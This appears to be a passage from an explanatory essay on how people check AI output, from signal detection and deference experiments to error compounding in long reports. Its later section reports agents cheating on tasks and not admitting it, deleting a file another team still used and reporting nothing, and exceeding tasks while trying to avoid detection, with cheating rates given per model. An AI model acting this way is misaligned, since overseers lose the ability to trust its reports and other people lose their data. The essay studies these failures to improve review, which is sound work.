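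Checking also takes longer for blind users. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), they described testing AI instructions for their software by carrying out each step, waiting for the screen reader and sometimes undoing the step to be safe. A job that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. One participant repeated some faulty instructions two or three times, thinking the mistake was their own.

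Comparing several apps doesn't always settle a question. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes two image-recognition apps that gave conflicting answers. Prior knowledge can help when users can't check an answer by sight. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught an error in a measurement task because they already knew the subject.

### From producing to verifying

People who use AI for a task do less of the work themselves and spend more of their effort checking and adapting the result. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using AI at work and compared the effort with that of doing the same task without AI. They reported that recalling information took less effort with AI in 72% of the examples where it applied, but that evaluation took less effort in only 55%. Evaluation took more effort in about 16% of examples, compared with 4% for recall.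 For factual work, Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it.

Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, which includes setting a goal and wording a prompt as well as checking. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 43%. Confidence in themselves raised the odds, by about 30% per point for confidence in doing the task alone and about 36% per point for confidence in evaluating the AI's work.

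General trust in AI had no clear link to reported critical thinking once Lee and colleagues accounted for people's confidence in AI at the particular task. The survey's findings are correlations, so they don't prove that confidence makes people careless. Some respondents may have been confident because the AI was reliable at that task, in which case less scrutiny was reasonable. The survey also gave people examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have prompted them to report more.

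Fifty-eight respondents described obstacles to checking a response, such as not knowing the subject well enough. People who use AI in an unfamiliar field can't compare the response with what they know, and they may not know which outside sources to trust.

### Checking only what looks suspicious

Suspicion can work well when a mistake is glaring. One analyst in Gu and colleagues' study investigated a figure of 2,800 flights because it seemed too high for one day. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to contain Bollywood films. Some of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues check only when they see something that looks wrong in this way.

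A person who checks only what looks odd will miss a wrong figure of a believable size, a real Bollywood film in the wrong place on the list, or a false sentence that reads as well as the true ones around it. After finding the odd-looking mistakes, they may conclude that there were no others.

Choosing items at random avoids this bias, but a small sample can easily miss errors. If 3 rows in a table of 100 are wrong, a random sample of 5 rows has about a 14% chance of including at least one. A sample of 30 raises the chance to 66%. Checks that cover the whole table, such as adding up a column or counting the rows, take less work and can catch errors even when nothing looks wrong.

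### Auditing a short table

Suppose the team lead asks her assistant to go through a folder of invoices and list every payment the team made to suppliers in June. Before she opens the table it produces, she writes down what must be true of it: every row should be a payment from June, each amount should be what the team paid, the total should equal the sum of the rows, and no payment should be missing.

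| Supplier | Date paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Print | 3 June | $420 |
| Brook Catering | 11 June | $310 |
| Corvid Software | 17 June | $1,150 |
| Dene Travel | 24 June | $680 |
| **Total** | | **$2,560** |

She adds up the amounts and gets $2,560, which matches the total. The total could still be wrong if one of the rows is wrong.

Next she traces one row to its source. She picks Corvid Software because it is the largest payment. The invoice is for $1,510, but the assistant had swapped two of the digits. Its addition was correct, so fixing that row brings the total to $2,920.

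To look for missing rows, she needs a list that the assistant didn't make. The invoice folder might be incomplete, so she uses the team's bank statement, which has five supplier payments in June, while the table has four. The assistant left out a second payment to Alder Print, for $95 on 28 June, perhaps because it already had a row for that supplier.

Adding the payment brings the total to $3,015, which matches the supplier payments on the statement. She hasn't traced the other three rows, but any mistakes left in their amounts would have to cancel out. If a colleague paid a supplier with a personal card, that payment won't be on the statement, and she will have to ask.

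## Why reviewers miss mistakes and reject correct answers

The team lead found two mistakes in her supplier table, but she can't judge from that how good she is at checking. She would also need to know how many mistakes she misses and how often she "corrects" something that was right. The second number matters because a reviewer could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

### Separating skill from suspicion

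Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses two rates to calculate separate scores for a reviewer's skill and their general readiness to object.

- **Hit rate (H)** is the share of wrong responses that the reviewer flags.
- **False-alarm rate (F)** is the share of right responses that the reviewer flags.
- **Sensitivity** is how well the reviewer tells wrong responses from right ones: **d′ = z(H) − z(F)**.
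- **The criterion** is how reluctant the reviewer is to flag anything: **c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2**.

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The theory assumes that every response arouses some suspicion, that wrong responses arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags a response when suspicion exceeds a threshold. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong responses from right ones. The reviewer tends to let doubtful responses through when c is positive and to flag them when c is negative.

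Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 responses, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right responses flagged | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 |

B catches four more mistakes than A, but only because B is more suspicious. B is slightly worse at telling right responses from wrong ones. If A were suspicious enough to catch 16 mistakes too, the formulas predict that A would wrongly flag about 20 right responses, compared with B's 24.

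An employer might still prefer B, who catches four more mistakes but raises 16 more false alarms. B is the better choice if a missed mistake does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can't distinguish skill at spotting mistakes from a general tendency to reject answers, because there are no correct answers to reject. Several of the experiments below have this limitation.

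### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured responses to both right and wrong answers in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven short puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

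Most participants had an optional chatbot beside each puzzle, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, when people opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer, they submitted that answer as their own 79.8% of the time. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42% of all such puzzles. Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers 73.2% of the time.

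People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Chatbot users' average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and it wasn't noticeably lower among those who had faced more wrong answers.

The rate at which people followed the chatbot somewhat overstates its influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

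A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6% of puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people who weren't rushed. Rushed participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Because people in a hurry solve fewer puzzles on their own, they have more to gain from a correct answer, but they are unlikely to solve the puzzle after a wrong one.

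These participants had to give an answer, but a reviewer can often say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

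In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer that they had or could have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence when no money was at stake was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

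### What rewards and feedback change

Paying for accuracy helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the experiment that repeated this rule before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% without the payments, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. At those rates, the average person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

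Shaw and Nave got a larger improvement when they combined money with feedback. In their third experiment, 450 people worked online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and also learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| Among people who consulted the chatbot | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
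| Right answers overridden | 12.4% | 7.8% |

People in the rewarded group rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. If overriding the chatbot counts as flagging its answer as wrong, the override rates imply a rise in d′, a measure of how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, from about 0.3 to 1.2. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to do without it.

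That experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback without paying for accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The instructions warned that the "advisor" might not always be correct.

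The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth and last, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people then switched to its answer.

| Participant's own answer before the fifth conversation | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
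|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People learned to discount a bad assistant when they got feedback, but without it, four wrong answers in a row made no reliable difference to whether they accepted the next one. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance.

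Without feedback, unsure participants rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they followed the two equally readily. People also tended to trust the assistant from the start and lose that trust when they saw it fail.

Knowledge of the subject also mattered. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's track record couldn't explain the result. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, the assistant was about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth. So people were least able to spot a false argument on the questions where they had the most reason to ask for help.

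Few workplaces give feedback as quickly as these experiments did. If the team lead forwards a summary with a false decision in it, she may not find out until an order arrives weeks later, and she may never connect the order to the summary.

### When the right answer is on the page

People might accept wrong answers simply because they can't work out the right ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, largely removed that difficulty by showing 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, along with a list stating whether each was correct. A proposed grade of 5 out of 10 appeared above it.

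Each teacher reviewed one exercise and entered a grade. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too generous. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from AI. Adjusted for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the proposed grade was too generous, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

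Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label explains only a small part of their error. Even when they thought a colleague had set the harsh grade, they were nearly 1.4 points off, and they were further off with generous grades, whether labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. Some teachers may have been giving credit for effort or disagreeing with the marking scheme, which would also count as error in the study.

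In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said of the teachers that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". They had rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet they deferred to it more when it was harsh.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI system look capable. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for most of the effect, but this is hard to reconcile with the teachers' low average rating of the AI's ability. The teachers also gave those ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

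### Whether it is reasonable to defer

There is a good case that many of these people acted reasonably. If a system is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time, a person who can't tell which answers are wrong does best by accepting all of them. Experiments make this policy look bad by including far more errors than most users encounter.

Shaw and Nave accept part of this argument and write that what they call cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their figures support the argument more strongly than that name suggests. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people kept using it in the same way, it would improve their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, and they would solve about 69% of the puzzles if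 it was right 95% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence by using an AI that was nearly always wrong, so that following it couldn't be sensible delegation. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knows when making it. Participants had no particular reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions to defeat this model. Three newer models often got all but the hardest question right, so someone used to a better assistant had some grounds for trust. The experiments show that deferring led to wrong answers, but not that it was unreasonable. They also leave open whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

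The defence is weaker for people who received feedback. Unsure participants who had just seen the assistant fail four times out of four had direct evidence against it, yet 61% still switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would switch by chance. Only 21% of those who had been confident and right switched, too few to rule out chance. People who received no feedback are easier to defend. In the first two experiments, they had answered only 49% of the original questions correctly, no better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an argument.

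The teachers had the least reason to defer to the AI. They could work out the grade from the list in front of them, so they didn't need to rely on the AI's general accuracy.

The high error rate in experiments may also make people look better at catching mistakes than they are, because people grow less vigilant when mistakes are rare, as the airport screeners described earlier did. Experiments can therefore overestimate how many wrong answers people accept in a week while underestimating their chance of missing any particular one.

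Accepting nearly everything from a reliable system can be a sensible way to get through ordinary work, but it doesn't count as reviewing that work. If an employer asks a team lead to check AI summaries before they go to clients, and she approves all of them, the clients get the same summaries they would have got without her.

### Rejecting correct answers

As systems improve, wrongly rejected answers can outnumber wrongly accepted ones. Suppose people consult a chatbot 1,000 times and it is right 950 times. In the first puzzle experiment, people overrode 7.3% of right answers and 20.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, they would reject about 69 right answers and accept about 40 wrong ones, and only about one override in eight would be justified. People would probably override less often as the chatbot improved, so the example only illustrates how the proportions can shift.

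In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made too little use of good advice. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with an AI estimate of the chance that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true, and they explained this to participants. People could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgement and saw the right answer after each one.

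Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others. When its estimate was 50%, which is no help, they were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have scored higher by copying it.

The main cause seems to have been that participants trusted their own research too much, rather than the AI too little. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of the wrong judgements came from combining the two sources of information badly.

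The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. People can work less because of the AI's confidence and still disregard its answer. For example, someone can do a quick search because the AI seems sure, misread the first result and trust that result over the AI. In this experiment, the reduced effort seems to have done only modest harm to the quality of what people found.

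In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4o, without web access, judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. This arrangement got 74.9% right, compared with 72.3% when people saw the AI's estimates and judged every statement themselves. The researchers estimate that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, human judgement would add almost nothing on this task.

Professionals make similar errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can lead to overconfidence when the two agree. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between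 two separate tests.

The form of the advice may help explain why people readily followed the chatbots but resisted the fact-checking estimates. The fact-checkers saw only a percentage, while the puzzle solvers got an answer with an explanation. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line message stating the answer, the share of people who gave up a correct answer they had been confident in fell from 42% to 17%.

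The study designs also differ in which error they can reveal. People lose accuracy by following the AI when researchers have planted wrong answers, but when the AI's confidence is well founded, they usually lose accuracy by overriding its confident estimates. A reviewer who tends to stick with their own answer could therefore look careful in the first kind of study and overconfident in the second.

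## Why longer and more complex responses are harder to check

People in most of those experiments judged one thing at a time, such as a puzzle answer or a grade, but a single response at work may contain a hundred things to judge. Gordon and colleagues warned in 2023 that auditing gets harder as responses become more complex. Complexity involves several separate problems. A longer response makes more claims, and some of them depend on others. It can leave things out without looking incomplete, and it can cover subjects the user doesn't know. It may also look more finished than it is. An AI system that also takes actions can change things its text doesn't mention.

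### How mistakes add up

Suppose the team lead asks her assistant for a report comparing suppliers, and each claim in it has a 1% chance of being wrong, whether or not the other claims are right. A report with n claims then has a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing no mistakes. That is about 90% for a report with 10 claims and 37% for one with 100, even though the assistant is equally accurate in both.

Checking helps, as long as she checks most of the report. The figures below assume that she correctly repairs every mistake she finds.

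| What she does with the 100-claim report | Chance that no mistake remains |
|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 37% |
| Checks 30 claims at random and catches 80% of the mistakes among them | 47% |
| Checks all 100 claims and catches 80% of the mistakes | 82% |
| Checks all 100 claims and catches 95% of the mistakes | 95% |

Checking 30 claims adds only ten points because the other 70 remain unchecked. Even if she caught every mistake among the 30, the figure would reach only 49%.

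If she checks every claim in the long report and catches 80% of the mistakes, the report has an 82% chance of being error-free, compared with 90% for the short report with no checking. At two minutes per claim, checking would take her 20 minutes for the short report's 10 claims and three hours and 20 minutes for the long report's 100. If she got tired and caught only 60% of the mistakes, the long report's chance of being error-free would drop to 67%.

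A report with no mistakes is a demanding standard, though. If only one mistake in ten would affect her choice of supplier, the unchecked 100-claim report has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes that would affect it. This is a good reason to start with the claims her decision depends on, rather than pick the 30 to check at random.

### When claims depend on one another

Mistakes often share a cause, but the calculation assumes they are independent. Suppose all 100 claims are prices that the assistant converted from euros at one exchange rate, and there is a 1% chance that it used the wrong rate. The report would then be entirely right 99% of the time, rather than 37%. The average number of wrong claims per report would still be one, because on average one report in 100 would have all 100 prices wrong. If the assistant used ten exchange rates for ten prices each, and each rate had its own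 1% chance of being wrong, the report would be entirely right 90% of the time.

If the same mistake affects every price, the user can find it by checking any one of them, provided she can recognise it. But if the assistant misread her request and she doesn't notice, checking all 100 claims is no better than checking one. The 82% in the table applies if she has an independent 80% chance of catching each mistake. When the mistakes share a cause, she will probably catch all of them or none.

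A mistake does more damage in a long calculation than in a list of separate claims, because each step uses the result of the one before. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the whole calculation has a 37% chance of being right, the same as for 100 separate claims. But the list still has 99 right claims on average. In the calculation, everything after the first mistake is suspect, and on average only about 63 steps come before any mistake.

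When a step in a long response produces a wrong number, the later steps may follow correctly from it. A reviewer who tests whether each line follows from the previous one can then find the mistake only at the step where it enters. If a response has 100 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 at random will miss it 70% of the time.

Claims can also contradict each other. Going from 10 claims to 100 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 45 to 4,950. Readers don't compare every pair, and a reader who has forgotten page 2 by the time she reaches page 30 won't notice that the two pages give different delivery dates.

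### Omissions and unfamiliar subjects

This arithmetic leaves out omissions because it counts only what the report states. If a report compares five suppliers, the team lead may notice that her usual printer is missing. If it compares 80, she would need her own list of suppliers to check against the report line by line.

A long report is also more likely to cover topics she couldn't have written about herself. She can check a price, but not whether a clause limits the supplier's liability. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims are about contract law, and she catches none of the mistakes in those but still catches 80% of the mistakes in the others. The chance that no mistake remains falls from 82% to 70%, and spending longer on the legal claims won't help if she doesn't know what to look for.

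Gordon and colleagues quote an early user of OpenAI's Code Interpreter who found that it made logical mistakes "that only an expert could have caught." They also cite researchers who studied language models in mathematics and warned that a model's mathematical writing can be very convincing and still be wrong.

An explanation from the AI may not make a complex response easier to check. Feigh cites a study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed help most. Users' self-confidence may matter too. Gordon and colleagues describe a software engineering teacher, Michael Hilton, who introduced a code-writing model to a class. Confident students quickly accepted or rejected its suggestions, while less confident ones got stuck trying to understand bad code. This is one teacher's impression, but it is plausible that people who blame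 themselves for the difficulty spend longer on faulty work before rejecting it.

### Work that looks finished

Feigh also cites research showing that people find a text more credible when it is easy to read. AI systems write fluently whether or not they are right, so good prose and tidy formatting are poor evidence that someone took care over the content.

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, studied how people behave when Claude produces something polished. Its *AI Fluency Index* uses a list of 24 behaviours that it associates with working well with AI, 11 of which are visible in a chat. An AI model labelled which of the 11 appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

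| What the user did | Difference when the conversation produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated on earlier replies | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked the AI to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

People who wanted an artifact gave more direction but asked fewer questions about the result. All three forms of scrutiny were slightly less common, each appearing in three to five fewer conversations per hundred.

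Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It says they may instead be making artifacts for tasks where facts matter less than appearance or function, such as designing an app's screens. Or they may check the result where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is strong for code. Running the code was by far the most common check among the researchers O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, and it usually happens outside a chat. This explanation accounts less well for the drop in comments about missing context, because a user who found something missing while testing an app would have good reason to return and mention it.

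Anthropic's other main finding is that users who iterated showed an average of 2.67 other behaviours on the list, compared with 1.33 for those who didn't. It defines iteration as building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first reply and moving on, and found it in 85.7% of the conversations. Users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

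Anthropic's advice to treat a first response as a starting point is sensible, but this result is weak support for it. A longer conversation offers more chances for any behaviour to appear. People who spot a problem also have a reason to keep talking, so the scrutiny may cause the iteration. And the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out everyone who accepted the first reply and stopped there.

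The artifact result is more surprising because more iteration generally goes with more scrutiny. Conversations with artifacts involved more iteration but less scrutiny.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Suppose a developer asks one to fix the way an online shop calculates delivery charges. An hour later it has changed 40 files and reports that all the tests pass. To judge the work, the developer has to establish:

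- what the agent took the task to be
- what each changed piece of code did before, and which other parts of the shop rely on it
- why the agent changed it, and whether a smaller change would have been enough
- whether the tests cover delivery charges at all, and whether the agent altered them
- which commands the agent ran, and what they changed outside the code.

When a colleague writes a code change, the developer checking it can ask the colleague about most of what they need to know. With an agent's change, the developer can learn only part of this from the new code. Some of the rest is in the agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, actions and results, which some interfaces display in condensed form.

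The record of what a model did may leave out its reasons. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A developer who reads such a model's trajectory might see every command it ran and still not know why it ran them.

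Asking the agent afterwards doesn't replace checking its work. CyberScoop reported that in tests by the same institute, models cheated to complete a task without acknowledging it. When users challenged them, fewer than half of the models called the rule-breaking wrong.

An agent's actions may also have effects that don't appear in anything it hands over. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only whether there was more free space would have approved the work.

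The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, according to *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into a rate because the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

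METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a smaller and more selective catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive people or avoid detection. A reviewer can't rely on the agent's own summary to reveal that kind of problem.

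### How often agents cheat

This sort of cheating is usually called reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is a particular problem for reviewers because passing the checks makes work look finished.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal's article lists results for several more of these models than the tracker's front page does.

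| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences in this table may not mean much, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences should affect how a person reviews responses. If a developer's tasks resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, then over 200 tasks GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat once or twice, Gemini 4 Neon 16 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 126 times. Real tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

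Cheating also breaks the earlier arithmetic's assumption that a reviewer will keep catching the same share of mistakes. Ordinary mistakes have no connection with the check that might reveal them, so a reviewer who catches 80% of them can expect to keep doing so. But when an agent cheats, it produces wrong work that passes the check, so a developer who relies on the test results might catch most ordinary mistakes and none of the cheats.

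Efroni notes that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* avoids the problem by planting known loopholes in its tasks, so software can detect when an agent uses one. This works for measuring models, but a developer with a real task usually doesn't know where the loopholes are.

The best models cheat so rarely that reviewers tend to miss it, just as airport screeners tend to miss items they rarely see. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks, for example, does so about once in 125.

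### Whether AI still saves time

AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19% in METR's 2025 trial, a result that Feigh cites. One possible reason is the time it takes to understand and correct AI-written code. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, on Language Log, reproduces the trial's abstract.

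The developers knew the code well, which should have made it easier to check the AI's work. It also let them do the tasks quickly on their own, so the AI could save them less time.

METR (2026) reported a second experiment with newer tools, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect could range from a large speedup to a 9% slowdown.

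METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to be missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. It calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

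Like the 19%, these percentages don't separate reviewing from the rest of the work. A developer could finish equally fast because the code is better and needs less review, or because they have stopped reviewing it carefully. Some participants told METR that the quality of their code, the amount of documentation and the number of tests they wrote differed between the two conditions.

The developers' working habits had also changed. Some found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. This makes good use of the wait, but the developer comes back to a finished change without having seen how it was made, and has to start the reconstruction described above from scratch.

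### When output outgrows the capacity to check it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this problem affects the whole economy because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task. They argue that the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check will keep growing until checking limits economic growth more than intelligence does.

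Murray argues in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that verification depends on human time and experience, which are scarce, and that competition pushes companies to use AI output before anyone has fully checked it. Hidden mistakes then build up, and the economy can become "hollow", with output rising while its quality and usefulness lag behind. AI may also reduce the supply of future reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing it in junior jobs, and AI is taking over some of those jobs. Murray cites a 16% fall in employment among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

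In a hypothetical office, a reviewer can check 100 documents a day and catches 60% of the faulty ones.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents produced per day | 80 | 400 |
| Share that are faulty | 5% | 2% |
| Documents checked | 80 | 100 |
| Faulty documents that get through | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Although the reviewer is working harder and the documents are better, more than four times as many faulty ones get through as before. That increase supports Catalini and colleagues, but faulty documents now make up 1.7% of everything that leaves the office, down from 2%, so the average document is slightly more reliable. If AI cut the fault rate to 0.4%, only about 1.4 faulty documents a day would get through, fewer than at the start. Whether an economy becomes hollow depends on whether error rates fall more slowly than output grows, which has to be measured.

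Catalini and colleagues have built a theory, and the evidence Murray reports is mainly about what AI can produce. For example, accuracy on one coding test rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. Output improved quickly, but the test doesn't measure how much of it people leave unchecked.

### Complex outputs that are cheap to test

Longer outputs don't always take longer to check. A timetable for 60 teachers is hard to produce, but a short program can quickly check every entry to confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once, so the user doesn't have to rely on checking a sample.

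Murray writes that companies have mostly adopted AI where they can check its output quickly, and gives summaries, images and code as examples. But summaries aren't quick to check if the reader cares about omissions, and code is quick to check only if the user has a good test.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of testing that takes people little effort. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read the steps to know that the conclusion follows, so a proof of 100,000 lines needs little more human attention than one of 100 lines.

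Even when an AI supplies a computer-checked proof, someone has to confirm that it proved the right statement. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts lists, and the AI proves that its program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The user has to notice that the statement needs a second condition, that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Checking two conditions is far easier than checking a long program, but only if the user can say precisely what they want.

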